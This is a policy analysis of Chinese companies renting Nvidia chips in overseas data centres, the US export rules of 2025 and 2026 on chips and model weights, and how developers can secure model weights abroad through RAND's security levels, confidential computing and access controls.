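The military value of a rental depends on its size and length. Suppose a customer rents 2,300 Blackwell chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and uses them all to train one model. Each chip can do 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the customer gets 40 per cent of that in practice:

2,300 × 7,776,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The speed is Nvidia's rating for a B200 chip in a standard eight-chip server, using 16-bit numbers and none of the shortcuts that double its advertised figure. Nvidia rates the chips in GB200 racks, the kind Indosat bought, about a tenth higher, at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would raise the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training with 8-bit numbers, as some developers do, could nearly double that total.

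The 40 per cent figure allows for time chips spend waiting for data or for each other. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. Assuming that all the chips work on one model for 90 days is more generous, because developers also need computing for experiments and lose time to breakdowns.

Meta says training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so this rental would supply a little over two fifths of that. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used less computation for its V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and used 37 billion parameters for each one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. The customer could therefore train a model like V3 almost five times.

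Better models than either have appeared since, but developers have also learned to get much more out of the same amount of computing. A well-managed company that started such a training run now could expect a considerably stronger model than V3. That model could be useful to a company or an army, though the calculation can't show whether it would give an army anything that freely available Chinese models don't.

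At the price implied by the Osaka contract, renting the racks for 90 days would cost about $15 million, compared with roughly $100 million to buy them. A short rental might cost more per hour than that, but a start-up could still afford it.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the law when it took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau will judge applications to supply data centres that have large Chinese customers case by case, rather than refuse them all.

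A data centre may provide Chinese companies with up to 12 million units of "total processing performance" before the licence requirement applies, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's score in these units is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For a B200 that is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000, so about 333 chips reach the limit. All the known Blackwell deals are far above it:

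| Customer and place | Chips reported | Multiple of the limit | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,300 | 7 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent (reported), Osaka and Sydney | Up to 15,000 | 45 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 108 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

The table treats every chip as a B200 and uses the same assumptions as the example. The B300s in Sydney have a higher score than the B200, so Tencent's multiple would be larger if it rents them all.

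The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if that company had no part in buying the chips. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will accept comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

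The rule's implications for earlier deals are less certain. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Under the interpretations published in 2009 and 2014, the arrangements of INF, ByteDance and Tencent look lawful as reported. A hidden Chinese owner or a known military purpose could have made any of them unlawful, but nobody has publicly shown either.

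A Chinese company could stay under the limit by renting 300 chips from each of several unconnected operators. BIS counts data centres together when they are networked to share work, as a customer would want for one large training run. Separate clusters would still be good for experiments and running finished models. On the assumptions above, even 332 B200s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in a little over four months. The rule would slow a company that wants to train frontier models much more than an army unit that needs one competent model.

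Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance and Tencent run enormous recommender systems, but the same chips can train a language model. An operator that hosts chips for TikTok's recommendations has to make sure that ByteDance is not using them for something else.

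BIS added a separate licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that report their shipments are exempt. The list does not include any Gulf state, nor Japan or Australia, where Datasection has its chips. BIS also threatened import restrictions or a lower status under American export law for countries that tolerate evasion.

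According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS will still have to process the applications.

The November rule still affects renting only through the supply of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting the Commerce Department control remote access itself. This could include access to chips in the United States, which the November rule does not cover. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it was not yet law when International Business Times reported on it in mid-November.

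### No known case in the Gulf

No comparable case of a Chinese company renting chips in the Gulf has come to light. One likely reason is that advanced chips bound for the Gulf have needed a US export licence since 2023, while those bound for Indonesia, Malaysia and Japan did not. BIS could refuse a licence for the Gulf or attach conditions about customers. Microsoft's agreement with G42 also prohibited letting Chinese companies train models with Microsoft's technology. The US licensed few chips for the region until late 2025, so a company that wanted 2,300 of them quickly could get them more easily elsewhere.

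G42 said it was losing customers to less strict competitors, which may include the clouds in Southeast Asia and Japan. If the November rule closes those clouds to large Chinese customers, some of them may try the Gulf instead, probably through intermediaries.

A rental in the Gulf could also have gone unnoticed. Reporters uncovered the deals in Jakarta and Osaka largely through people who knew about them, and business people in Abu Dhabi may be less willing to talk. Since the deals were legal, the providers had no duty to report them. The November rule now appears to apply to large rentals in the UAE too, although some Emirati companies no longer need a licence merely because of where they are.

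### What a provider can find out

A provider starts a know-your-customer check by asking for registration papers, the names of the owners, the source of payment and the purpose of the work. It compares the answers with public records and may notice, for example, that a firm founded last month with two employees wants $50 million of computing. The November rule requires suppliers and data centres to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership.

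These checks work against careless customers, but a customer could get around them by having a friend in Singapore register a company that rents from a broker in Dubai, which in turn rents from the data centre. The data centre would see only the broker, and every document it received might be genuine. Tencent reportedly reached Datasection through a third party, though it is not known whether it did so for commercial reasons or for secrecy. To find the real user, the data centre has to make each intermediary name its own customers and then verify the answers, which is harder because company registers in some countries don't show who owns a company.

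Better customer checks would not have changed the best-known cases, because the providers seem to have known who their customers were. Indosat found its customer, INF, before it bought the servers. Knowing that a customer is Chinese achieves little unless the provider has a reason to refuse it, and the law has given providers such a reason only since November 2026.

Monitoring how customers use the chips can reveal some things that their paperwork hides. A provider can see how many chips an account uses, for how long, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. This is often enough to tell a large training run from a service that answers users' questions, without reading any of the customer's files. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange results. A service that answers questions tends to get busier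 and quieter with the time of day, and small groups of its chips can work independently.

The cloud operator will find it much harder to tell what a model is for, especially if the customer encrypts its data. Recent Nvidia chips can hide data and programs from the operator even while the programs are running, and honest customers, such as hospitals and banks, have good reasons to want this. Even without encryption, the operator may not learn much more, since the training data for a civilian and a military language model can be nearly the same.

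Encryption therefore weakens some rules more than others. A limit on the number of chips can still be enforced if the customer's identity is known. But the May 2025 guidance on military uses and the November exemption for recommender systems both depend on what the customer uses the chips for, and an operator may have little evidence of that beyond what the customer says.

Providers also have a financial reason not to investigate their customers closely. In June 2026, Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS. A large American provider with thousands of customers might well do so, but a company like Datasection, most of whose chips reportedly serve one customer, would risk its whole business by reporting that customer. Unannounced independent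 audits of customer lists, with access to usage records, would be more useful than a right to report.

### Is it better to rent than to sell?

Some people who want to limit China's computing power would rather have Chinese companies rent chips than buy them. Rented chips stay outside China, and the provider can close the account if the customer breaks the rules or relations between the countries get worse. The Chinese military would also be reluctant to put secret data on a server in Osaka, but it could use chips in China without foreigners watching. Training models abroad also gives Chinese companies less reason to order chips from Huawei.

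But closing an account does not recover a model that the customer has already trained. In the worked example, a provider that became suspicious in month four would be too late, because the model could already be running on Chinese chips in a military network. Being able to cut off access helps only if someone notices the problem during the training run, or if the customer needs the chips for years.

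The cloud provider also has to be willing to close the account. If the reported figures are right, Datasection spent $272 million on the Osaka chips and was relying on a $406 million contract to pay for them, so it could not easily turn that customer away. The American government cannot itself close an account in Japan, but it can threaten to withhold future chips. That would worry a company that expects to run more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, but would matter less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

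Chinese companies hurried to reserve capacity abroad before the November rule, which suggests that they think they could be cut off. Renting chips probably gives China less than owning the same chips for the same period. But a three-year contract covers much of the time in which an AI chip is among the most advanced, so a long rental comes close to a sale. And if the US government would not let Chinese companies buy the chips, renting them adds to China's computing power, even if the provider could easily end the rental.

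### Selling chips to China after all

Washington has allowed some of those sales since January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips going to China. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

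The buyer also has to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users who are based, or have parent companies, in China or seven other places. BIS asked for these customer checks inside China ten months before it applied a similar idea to clouds in Malaysia. It promised to confirm sellers' statements routinely, but it would need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China.

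Washington cleared selected Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000. The Chinese government approves each order separately and had held back deliveries for months.

An H200 does about 44 per cent as many 16-bit operations a second as a B200. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received therefore match roughly 4,400 B200s, nearly twice INF's cluster in Jakarta. A full allowance of 100,000 H200s would match about 44,000 B200s, more than the whole cluster planned in Malaysia. ByteDance would own those chips, so it could use them for as long as they lasted, and no foreign provider could switch them off.

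This makes it hard to argue that a modest rental in a third country is an intolerable danger. The January rule even kept a presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' purchases abroad, so ByteDance can hope for a licence to install H200s in Beijing but should expect a refusal if it tries to buy the same chips for Dubai. A critic of the Gulf projects can consistently answer that the sales to China were also a mistake and don't justify giving Chinese companies another way to use American chips, but that isn't American policy.

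Chinese companies still have reason to rent chips despite the sales. They can't legally buy Blackwell chips, which are faster and use less electricity for the same work. Beijing may also refuse imports that Washington has approved, but it has less control over what a subsidiary rents in Malaysia. A Chinese customer that managed to rent chips in Abu Dhabi would therefore mainly gain access to the newest generations, and some extra capacity when Beijing is slow to let chips in.

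## The 2025 US attempt to control the export of model weights

American export controls on AI long covered chips and the tools for making them. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended them to the models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or diffusion rule, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to any foreign country. It also capped the number of advanced chips most countries could import. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

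### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but made exceptions. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, got the easiest terms. A company based in one of them could import chips without a licence if it promised not to pass them to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing capacity to train a model covered by the new control on weights.

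China, Macau and the other places under an American arms embargo still faced a presumption of refusal. The caps applied to all remaining countries, a middle group that included the UAE and Saudi Arabia but also India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

A company's treatment under the rule depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it was located. G42 could not have been treated as a British company by opening an office in London, because its parent is in Abu Dhabi.

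### The caps, counted in chips

BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance, which it used again in its November 2026 rule on remote access. An H100 scores about 15,800 units and a B200 about 36,000, so the limits convert roughly as follows:

| Who could receive the chips | Limit in millions of units | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 |
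| A middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 | 119,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 141,000 |

The country limit was a total for all three years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse further licences once a country reached it. Chips for approved companies did not count towards the limit. BIS hoped this exemption would encourage companies to seek approval and accept the attached security conditions. It set approved companies' own limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

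The caps would have affected some of the later rentals to Chinese companies. Indosat's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta come to about 83 million units, three times what a buyer could import in a year without a licence. BIS would have presumed approval, since the chips would use only a tenth of Indonesia's allocation, but the application would have let it ask who the customer was. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia come to 1,296 million units, far more than Malaysia's whole allocation. ByteDance's supplier, Aolani, would have needed company approval, or Malaysia's government would have had to give assurances.

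The 5 gigawatts that G42's executives hoped for in the UAE could power at least 2.5 million H100s, which is 50 times the country limit and nearly eight times what one approved Emirati company could have had in 2027.

### Approval for whole companies

A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to become a "universal validated end user", a single approval that would let it build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It could put no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed up to 70,000 in the UAE. To fill the 5-gigawatt campus by itself, it would have had to own about 36 million.

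Companies from the middle group could apply for a "national" approval, which covered one country at a time and was subject to the quarterly limits in the table. They had to disclose their business with government and military bodies in China and the other embargoed countries. To apply, G42 would have had to disclose its Chinese connections to several American agencies.

Approved companies had to certify that they followed security guidelines. They also had to identify the other firms involved in a data centre if they could not vouch for everything themselves. BIS recognised that one company may own the building, another guard it, and a third own or run the servers. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. Companies with a universal approval also had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. These conditions were well suited to Abu Dhabi,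 where Khazna builds data centres that other companies use.

Three of the guidelines applied to any foreign building where an American or allied company stored controlled weights under the rule's main exception, even if the company had no approval for chips. BIS delayed these three until January 2026, perhaps because few sites were ready.

### How storing a model became an export

BIS created a new category for weights, 4E091. It covered every value a model learns in training, if the training used at least 10²⁶ operations and the developer had not published those values.

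An American company that copied controlled model weights from its server in Virginia to its server in Abu Dhabi was exporting them, even if it sold nothing and no one else ever accessed the copy. Moving that copy to Kenya would have been a reexport, and giving it to another company in Abu Dhabi would have been a transfer within the country. BIS placed no new restrictions on letting customers query the model over a network, because they received only answers.

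The control therefore did nothing about distillation. It also did little to restrict staff by nationality. Permanent employees of American and allied companies could see the weights without a deemed-export licence, so a Chinese citizen on Microsoft's permanent staff in Abu Dhabi could have worked with them.

A licence requirement lets the government refuse a risky recipient and make an honest one protect its copy, but it does not stop a thief. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the requirement was worthwhile because weights are so easy to copy and pass on, and a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

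### What it would have meant in Abu Dhabi

For a closed model above the threshold, the results would have been:

| What someone does | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| An American company keeps the weights on its own server in Abu Dhabi | No individual licence, if the site meets the three storage guidelines |
| The same company gives G42 a copy | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| An Emirati customer uses the model over a network | No new restriction |
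| G42 trains its own model on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi, then copies the weights to Kenya | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| G42 publishes that model's weights | No licence |

An American company could thus have run its best model in Abu Dhabi much as Microsoft says it runs American models there now. It would have had to store the weights more securely, but would not have needed Washington's permission each time it updated the model. The rule distinguished sharply between keeping the weights and handing them over, a distinction that Brad Smith's description of a "second phase" of Microsoft's deal with G42 had left unclear. Renting space in a building that G42 owned would probably have been allowed if G42's staff could not obtain the weights, though the storage guidelines would still have applied.

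Emirati companies had reason to object to the rule, because BIS claimed authority over weights that anyone abroad produced with controlled American chips. G42 could have paid for the chips, electricity and engineers, trained a model in the UAE, and still needed an American licence to copy the weights to its own data centre in another country.

Training the model in the United States would not have avoided the control. BIS told American cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if a customer with a parent in the middle group wanted to train such a model. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad and, if so, make sure someone applied for a licence.

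### Why published models were exempt

BIS did not control published weights, which anyone can download. In January 2025 it knew of no published model above 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that published models did more good than harm for the time being. Small companies built translation tools on them, and independent researchers used them to study the risks of AI. A company could also train a published model further and keep the improved version private without the control applying, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

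Under this exemption, a developer that could not send its weights to one company in Abu Dhabi could still have published them worldwide, including in China. BIS relied on commercial interest to prevent this, since a company that has spent heavily on a closed model rarely wants to give it away.

The exemption was also meant to cover closed models weaker than the best published one, because nobody would have reason to steal them. If a Chinese company had released a very strong model, American companies would have been free to export weaker closed models.

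### Testing the threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the number of operations used in training as a rough measure of a model's capability. Researchers had found that, for a given design, more computing generally produces a better model. Developers also set their computing budgets before training starts, so they would know early whether they needed a licence. BIS did not restrict smaller models because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had similar models. It expected the next generation, at around 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

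On the assumptions used earlier for INF Tech's rental, 14,300 B200s would reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A middle-group country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have reached that total in about two months. BIS nevertheless described the allocation as enough only for models "short of the frontier", so it evidently expected the frontier to move well past 10²⁶ by 2027.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. The 2025 rule would not have controlled these models' weights, so Anthropic could have given G42 a copy without asking BIS.

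This is a serious failure for a measure meant to pick out the most dangerous models, and it came within two years. The threshold can also err in the other direction. Suppose a company had trained a model in 2025 with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a year later someone published a better one that took only 3 × 10²⁵. BIS said it wanted to exempt closed models weaker than the best published one, but 4E091 as worded compared models by number of operations. Read literally, it would have kept the control on the older, weaker model because that model had used more computing.

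Outsiders would also have had trouble checking compliance. The rule let companies classify their own models, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high. An official who relied on such estimates could have accused a company of exporting a controlled model when the model was below the threshold.

The threshold was no more effective as a limit on rentals. Datasection in Tokyo would have had to promise not to rent outsiders enough capacity to train a controlled model. Its 15,000 chips could barely train such a model in 90 days, even if one customer used them all. Tencent could have trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 on a small fraction of those chips without Datasection breaking its promise.

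Computing still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the caps on chips did not depend on how efficiently anyone trained a model. The weakness was in using a fixed number of operations to decide which finished models were dangerous. BIS had said it would consider better measures when they became available. Tests of what a model can do would be the obvious candidate, but a company gets the results only after training the model, and the tests must be replaced often.

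### Was the rule worth its cost?

Trump's Commerce Department said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

BIS had forecast only about 800 additional filings, each of which takes an hour or two at most to prepare. This understates the burden because it leaves out the wait for an answer, the work of tracing a customer's ultimate parent and the cost of making a data centre more secure. Large cloud companies could absorb this burden more easily than small ones, so the rule may have favoured them.

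Partners had understandable reasons to take offence. The favoured group included Germany but not Poland, though both belong to NATO and the EU single market. The UAE hosts American troops, yet it would have received the same standard allocation as every other country in the middle group. BIS offered governments in that group a way to double their allocations, but only if they gave assurances that Washington did not ask of the 18 allies.

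Critics also feared that the rule would push customers towards China. For chips this fear was probably exaggerated, because China had a shortage of its own. It was more justified for models, since an Emirati company that could not obtain American weights could immediately download good Chinese ones. But the company could still have used the American model over a network, even from a server in Abu Dhabi. Only a customer that insisted on holding the weights itself, as a defence ministry might well do, had a strong reason to switch.

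BIS defended the rule by pointing to Chinese companies that had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. A worldwide requirement would have let it see large orders wherever they went, instead of adding countries to a list after each scandal. The rule also gave buyers a published schedule for three years, which is more than they have had since. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to influence the Trump administration. This was at least partly right, as the November 2026 rule again addressed Chinese companies' use of chips in third countries, though with a limit on customers instead of a cap on nations.

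The control on weights was the less burdensome half of the framework, because few American developers wanted to hand over their closed models anyway. It would mainly have forced them to store those models more securely abroad. The chip caps caused most of the resentment, and the Commerce Department could have dropped them and kept the storage conditions.

### Rescission by press release

The department instead set the whole rule aside in May 2025. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", told enforcement staff to ignore it and promised a replacement. In one version of the announcement, the department said it had "initiated" a rescission, and in another, dated a day later, that it had "announced" one.

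The department cannot repeal a regulation with a press release; it has to publish a new rule. It came close in February 2026, when BIS sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations. BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. In its regulatory agenda, the government had mentioned rescinding only "portions" of the diffusion rule, so some of it might have survived even if the new rule had been published.

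Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, concluded that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. It also found that the policy of not enforcing the rule was a rule too, so the department had to submit the policy to Congress before it could take effect. The department disagreed, arguing that it had only explained how it would use its discretion. GAO cannot force the department to enforce the diffusion rule, but the decision gives Congress grounds to review the policy.

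### The control on weights is still in the text

The diffusion rule's control on model weights remained in the regulations after the announcement that the rule was being rescinded, although people commonly describe the whole rule as rescinded. The regulations published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 1 April 2026 still required a licence to send 4E091 weights to "all destinations worldwide". The July 2026 rule on the UAE rewrote a neighbouring clause about chips but did not change this one. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) likewise found that BIS had not formally rescinded the framework.

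BIS still enforces the worldwide chip requirement for some destinations and for companies with Chinese parents (Federal Register notice, July 2026), but it has announced no such partial enforcement for weights. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, took the 2025 announcement to mean that companies could follow the regulations as they stood before January 2025. Those regulations contained no control aimed at weights, even for China, although older restrictions on supplying military users and blacklisted companies applied to models as they did to other goods.

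Since July 2026, G42 has been able to import advanced chips without a licence, but that approval does not cover model weights. The exception for weights depends on the diffusion rule's own list of 18 allies, and BIS did not add the UAE to that list when it moved the country to a favoured group. On paper, G42 may receive the chips to run a frontier model, but an American company would need a licence to give it a controlled model, and BIS should refuse that licence by default.

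That company would be relying on a press release. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned after GAO's decision that no legally valid action exempts companies from the diffusion rule, and a later administration could start enforcing it. The storage guidelines are not being enforced either, so an American company on the UAE's approved list can largely decide for itself how well to guard the weights it keeps in Abu Dhabi.

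## How well can model weights be guarded?

An American company that keeps a model in Abu Dhabi has to protect the model's intellectual property, which includes the methods its developers used to train it and the abilities that anyone can see in its answers, as well as its weights.

### What the law protects

American trade-secret law covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights and training methods normally qualify. Their owner can sue someone who steals them, and prosecutors can bring charges, as they did against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. But a court acts after the theft, and it can do little to a company in Shenzhen that has no property outside China.

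The law gives less protection to the abilities that show in a model's answers. A developer that sells answers to millions of customers would struggle to claim they are secret, and trade-secret law lets people study a product they have bought to find out how it works. Developers therefore rely on their terms of use, which commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the answers. Breaking these terms is usually a matter for a civil court, and the developer must first find out who the customer really was.

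Training methods are harder to protect than weights. The owner of a model can list every server that holds a copy of its weights, which are a large file, but the methods are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people hold a complete idea. To keep out the most capable states, a company might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and remote work. A Gulf data centre that only runs finished models has little need for the methods, so a developer can protect them by training elsewhere.

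### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for the security of weights. It is based largely on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It lists 38 ways to steal weights or imitate a model, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, and each level includes the defences of those below it.

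| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target they can find | Passwords with a second factor, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have not singled out the company | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
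| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Few central stores, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Encryption during use, hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

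The leading agencies can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A company at SL4 could therefore be fairly safe until a government decides that the company's model is worth a top-priority operation.

A strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. If a company encrypts its main copy of the weights perfectly but forgets an old copy on a test server, a thief will take the old copy.

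The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

There are too few known thefts to show how well model weights can be guarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

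RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the best models of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both developers had already given copies to selected outsiders. These cases are better evidence of the danger of giving G42 a copy than of the danger of keeping one on a server that Microsoft runs.

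### Where the laboratories stand

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It concentrates on work that companies must begin early, such as constructing special buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features.

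RAND's newer report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), gives a more optimistic assessment of data centres that only run models. It says companies could build them to SL5 today with proven technology, though users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter. The report recommends these centres for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, but says the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses.

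The companies' published standards are well below that. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April version of its safety policy, set a "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse. This level is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Anthropic's equivalent is its ASL-3 security standard. Among the attackers it covers are criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques (as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In May 2025 the company narrowed the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). A risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 defines sophisticated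 insiders as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, so the exclusion covered the employees best placed to take them.

Anthropic rewrote the policy the same month. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it now requires protection against insiders and recommends SL4 for the whole industry. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company argued some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them. That is understandable for a company in a race, but it gives each laboratory a reason to wait for the others.

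Neither Google's SL2+ nor Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard commits the company to stopping a state that specifically targets it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers have made no public commitment on security. The security of a data centre in Abu Dhabi should therefore be compared with the actual security of American sites, which probably could not keep out a determined Chinese operation either.

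### Keys that stay in America

A developer can put an encrypted copy of its weights in a foreign data centre and keep the key at home. The difficulty, which Brad Smith described in 2024, is that a chip needs readable weights to compute with them. Confidential computing, or encryption in use, deals with this by confining the readable copy to a protected part of the hardware. A careful version works like this:

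1. The drives in Abu Dhabi hold only encrypted weights.
2. When a server starts, a protected part of the chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads.
3. The chip signs this record with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, which makes the record very hard to forge.
4. The developer's computers in the United States compare the record with a list of approved software. They send the decryption key only if the two match.
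5. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the server's administrators and operating system cannot read.

Steps 2 to 4 are called remote attestation. They let a developer in California check what software is running in Abu Dhabi without trusting the people there. If the developer becomes suspicious, it can refuse to release the key the next time the server starts.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Commercial chips now offer versions of it, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor. They also note that commercial security designs exclude physical attacks, so manufacturers don't promise protection against someone with physical access to the hardware. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026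 research agenda, also treats today's protected hardware as insufficient for some highly sensitive national security uses.

Attestation also doesn't show whether the approved software is safe. If the software has a flaw, the developer will still release the key to it. The SL5 draft therefore allows only a small amount of tested and signed software near the weights, and bans staff from writing and running code there interactively.

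### Fewer copies and two signatures

Every copy of the weights gives a thief another target. In a May 2025 talk called *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights. Anthropic's risk report describes technical controls that stop anyone from saving weights outside the company's security perimeter, and only company-managed devices can log in to the systems that hold them.

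Developers of a popular service find it hard to limit the number of copies of the weights. Each group of chips that answers questions needs the weights in its own memory, so a large data centre may hold hundreds of working copies. Developers can still reduce how many permanent copies are kept on drives and how many people can access any copy. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

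Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights. The SL5 draft suggests splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so neither can decrypt the weights alone, even by ignoring the company's rules. These safeguards don't help much if one government can give orders to both people.

### Slowing down a thief

A company can also limit how fast data leaves the part of the network that holds the weights. The time a thief needs is the size of the model divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a one-terabyte model takes:

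- at 100 megabits a second: 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours;
- at 1 megabit a second: 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

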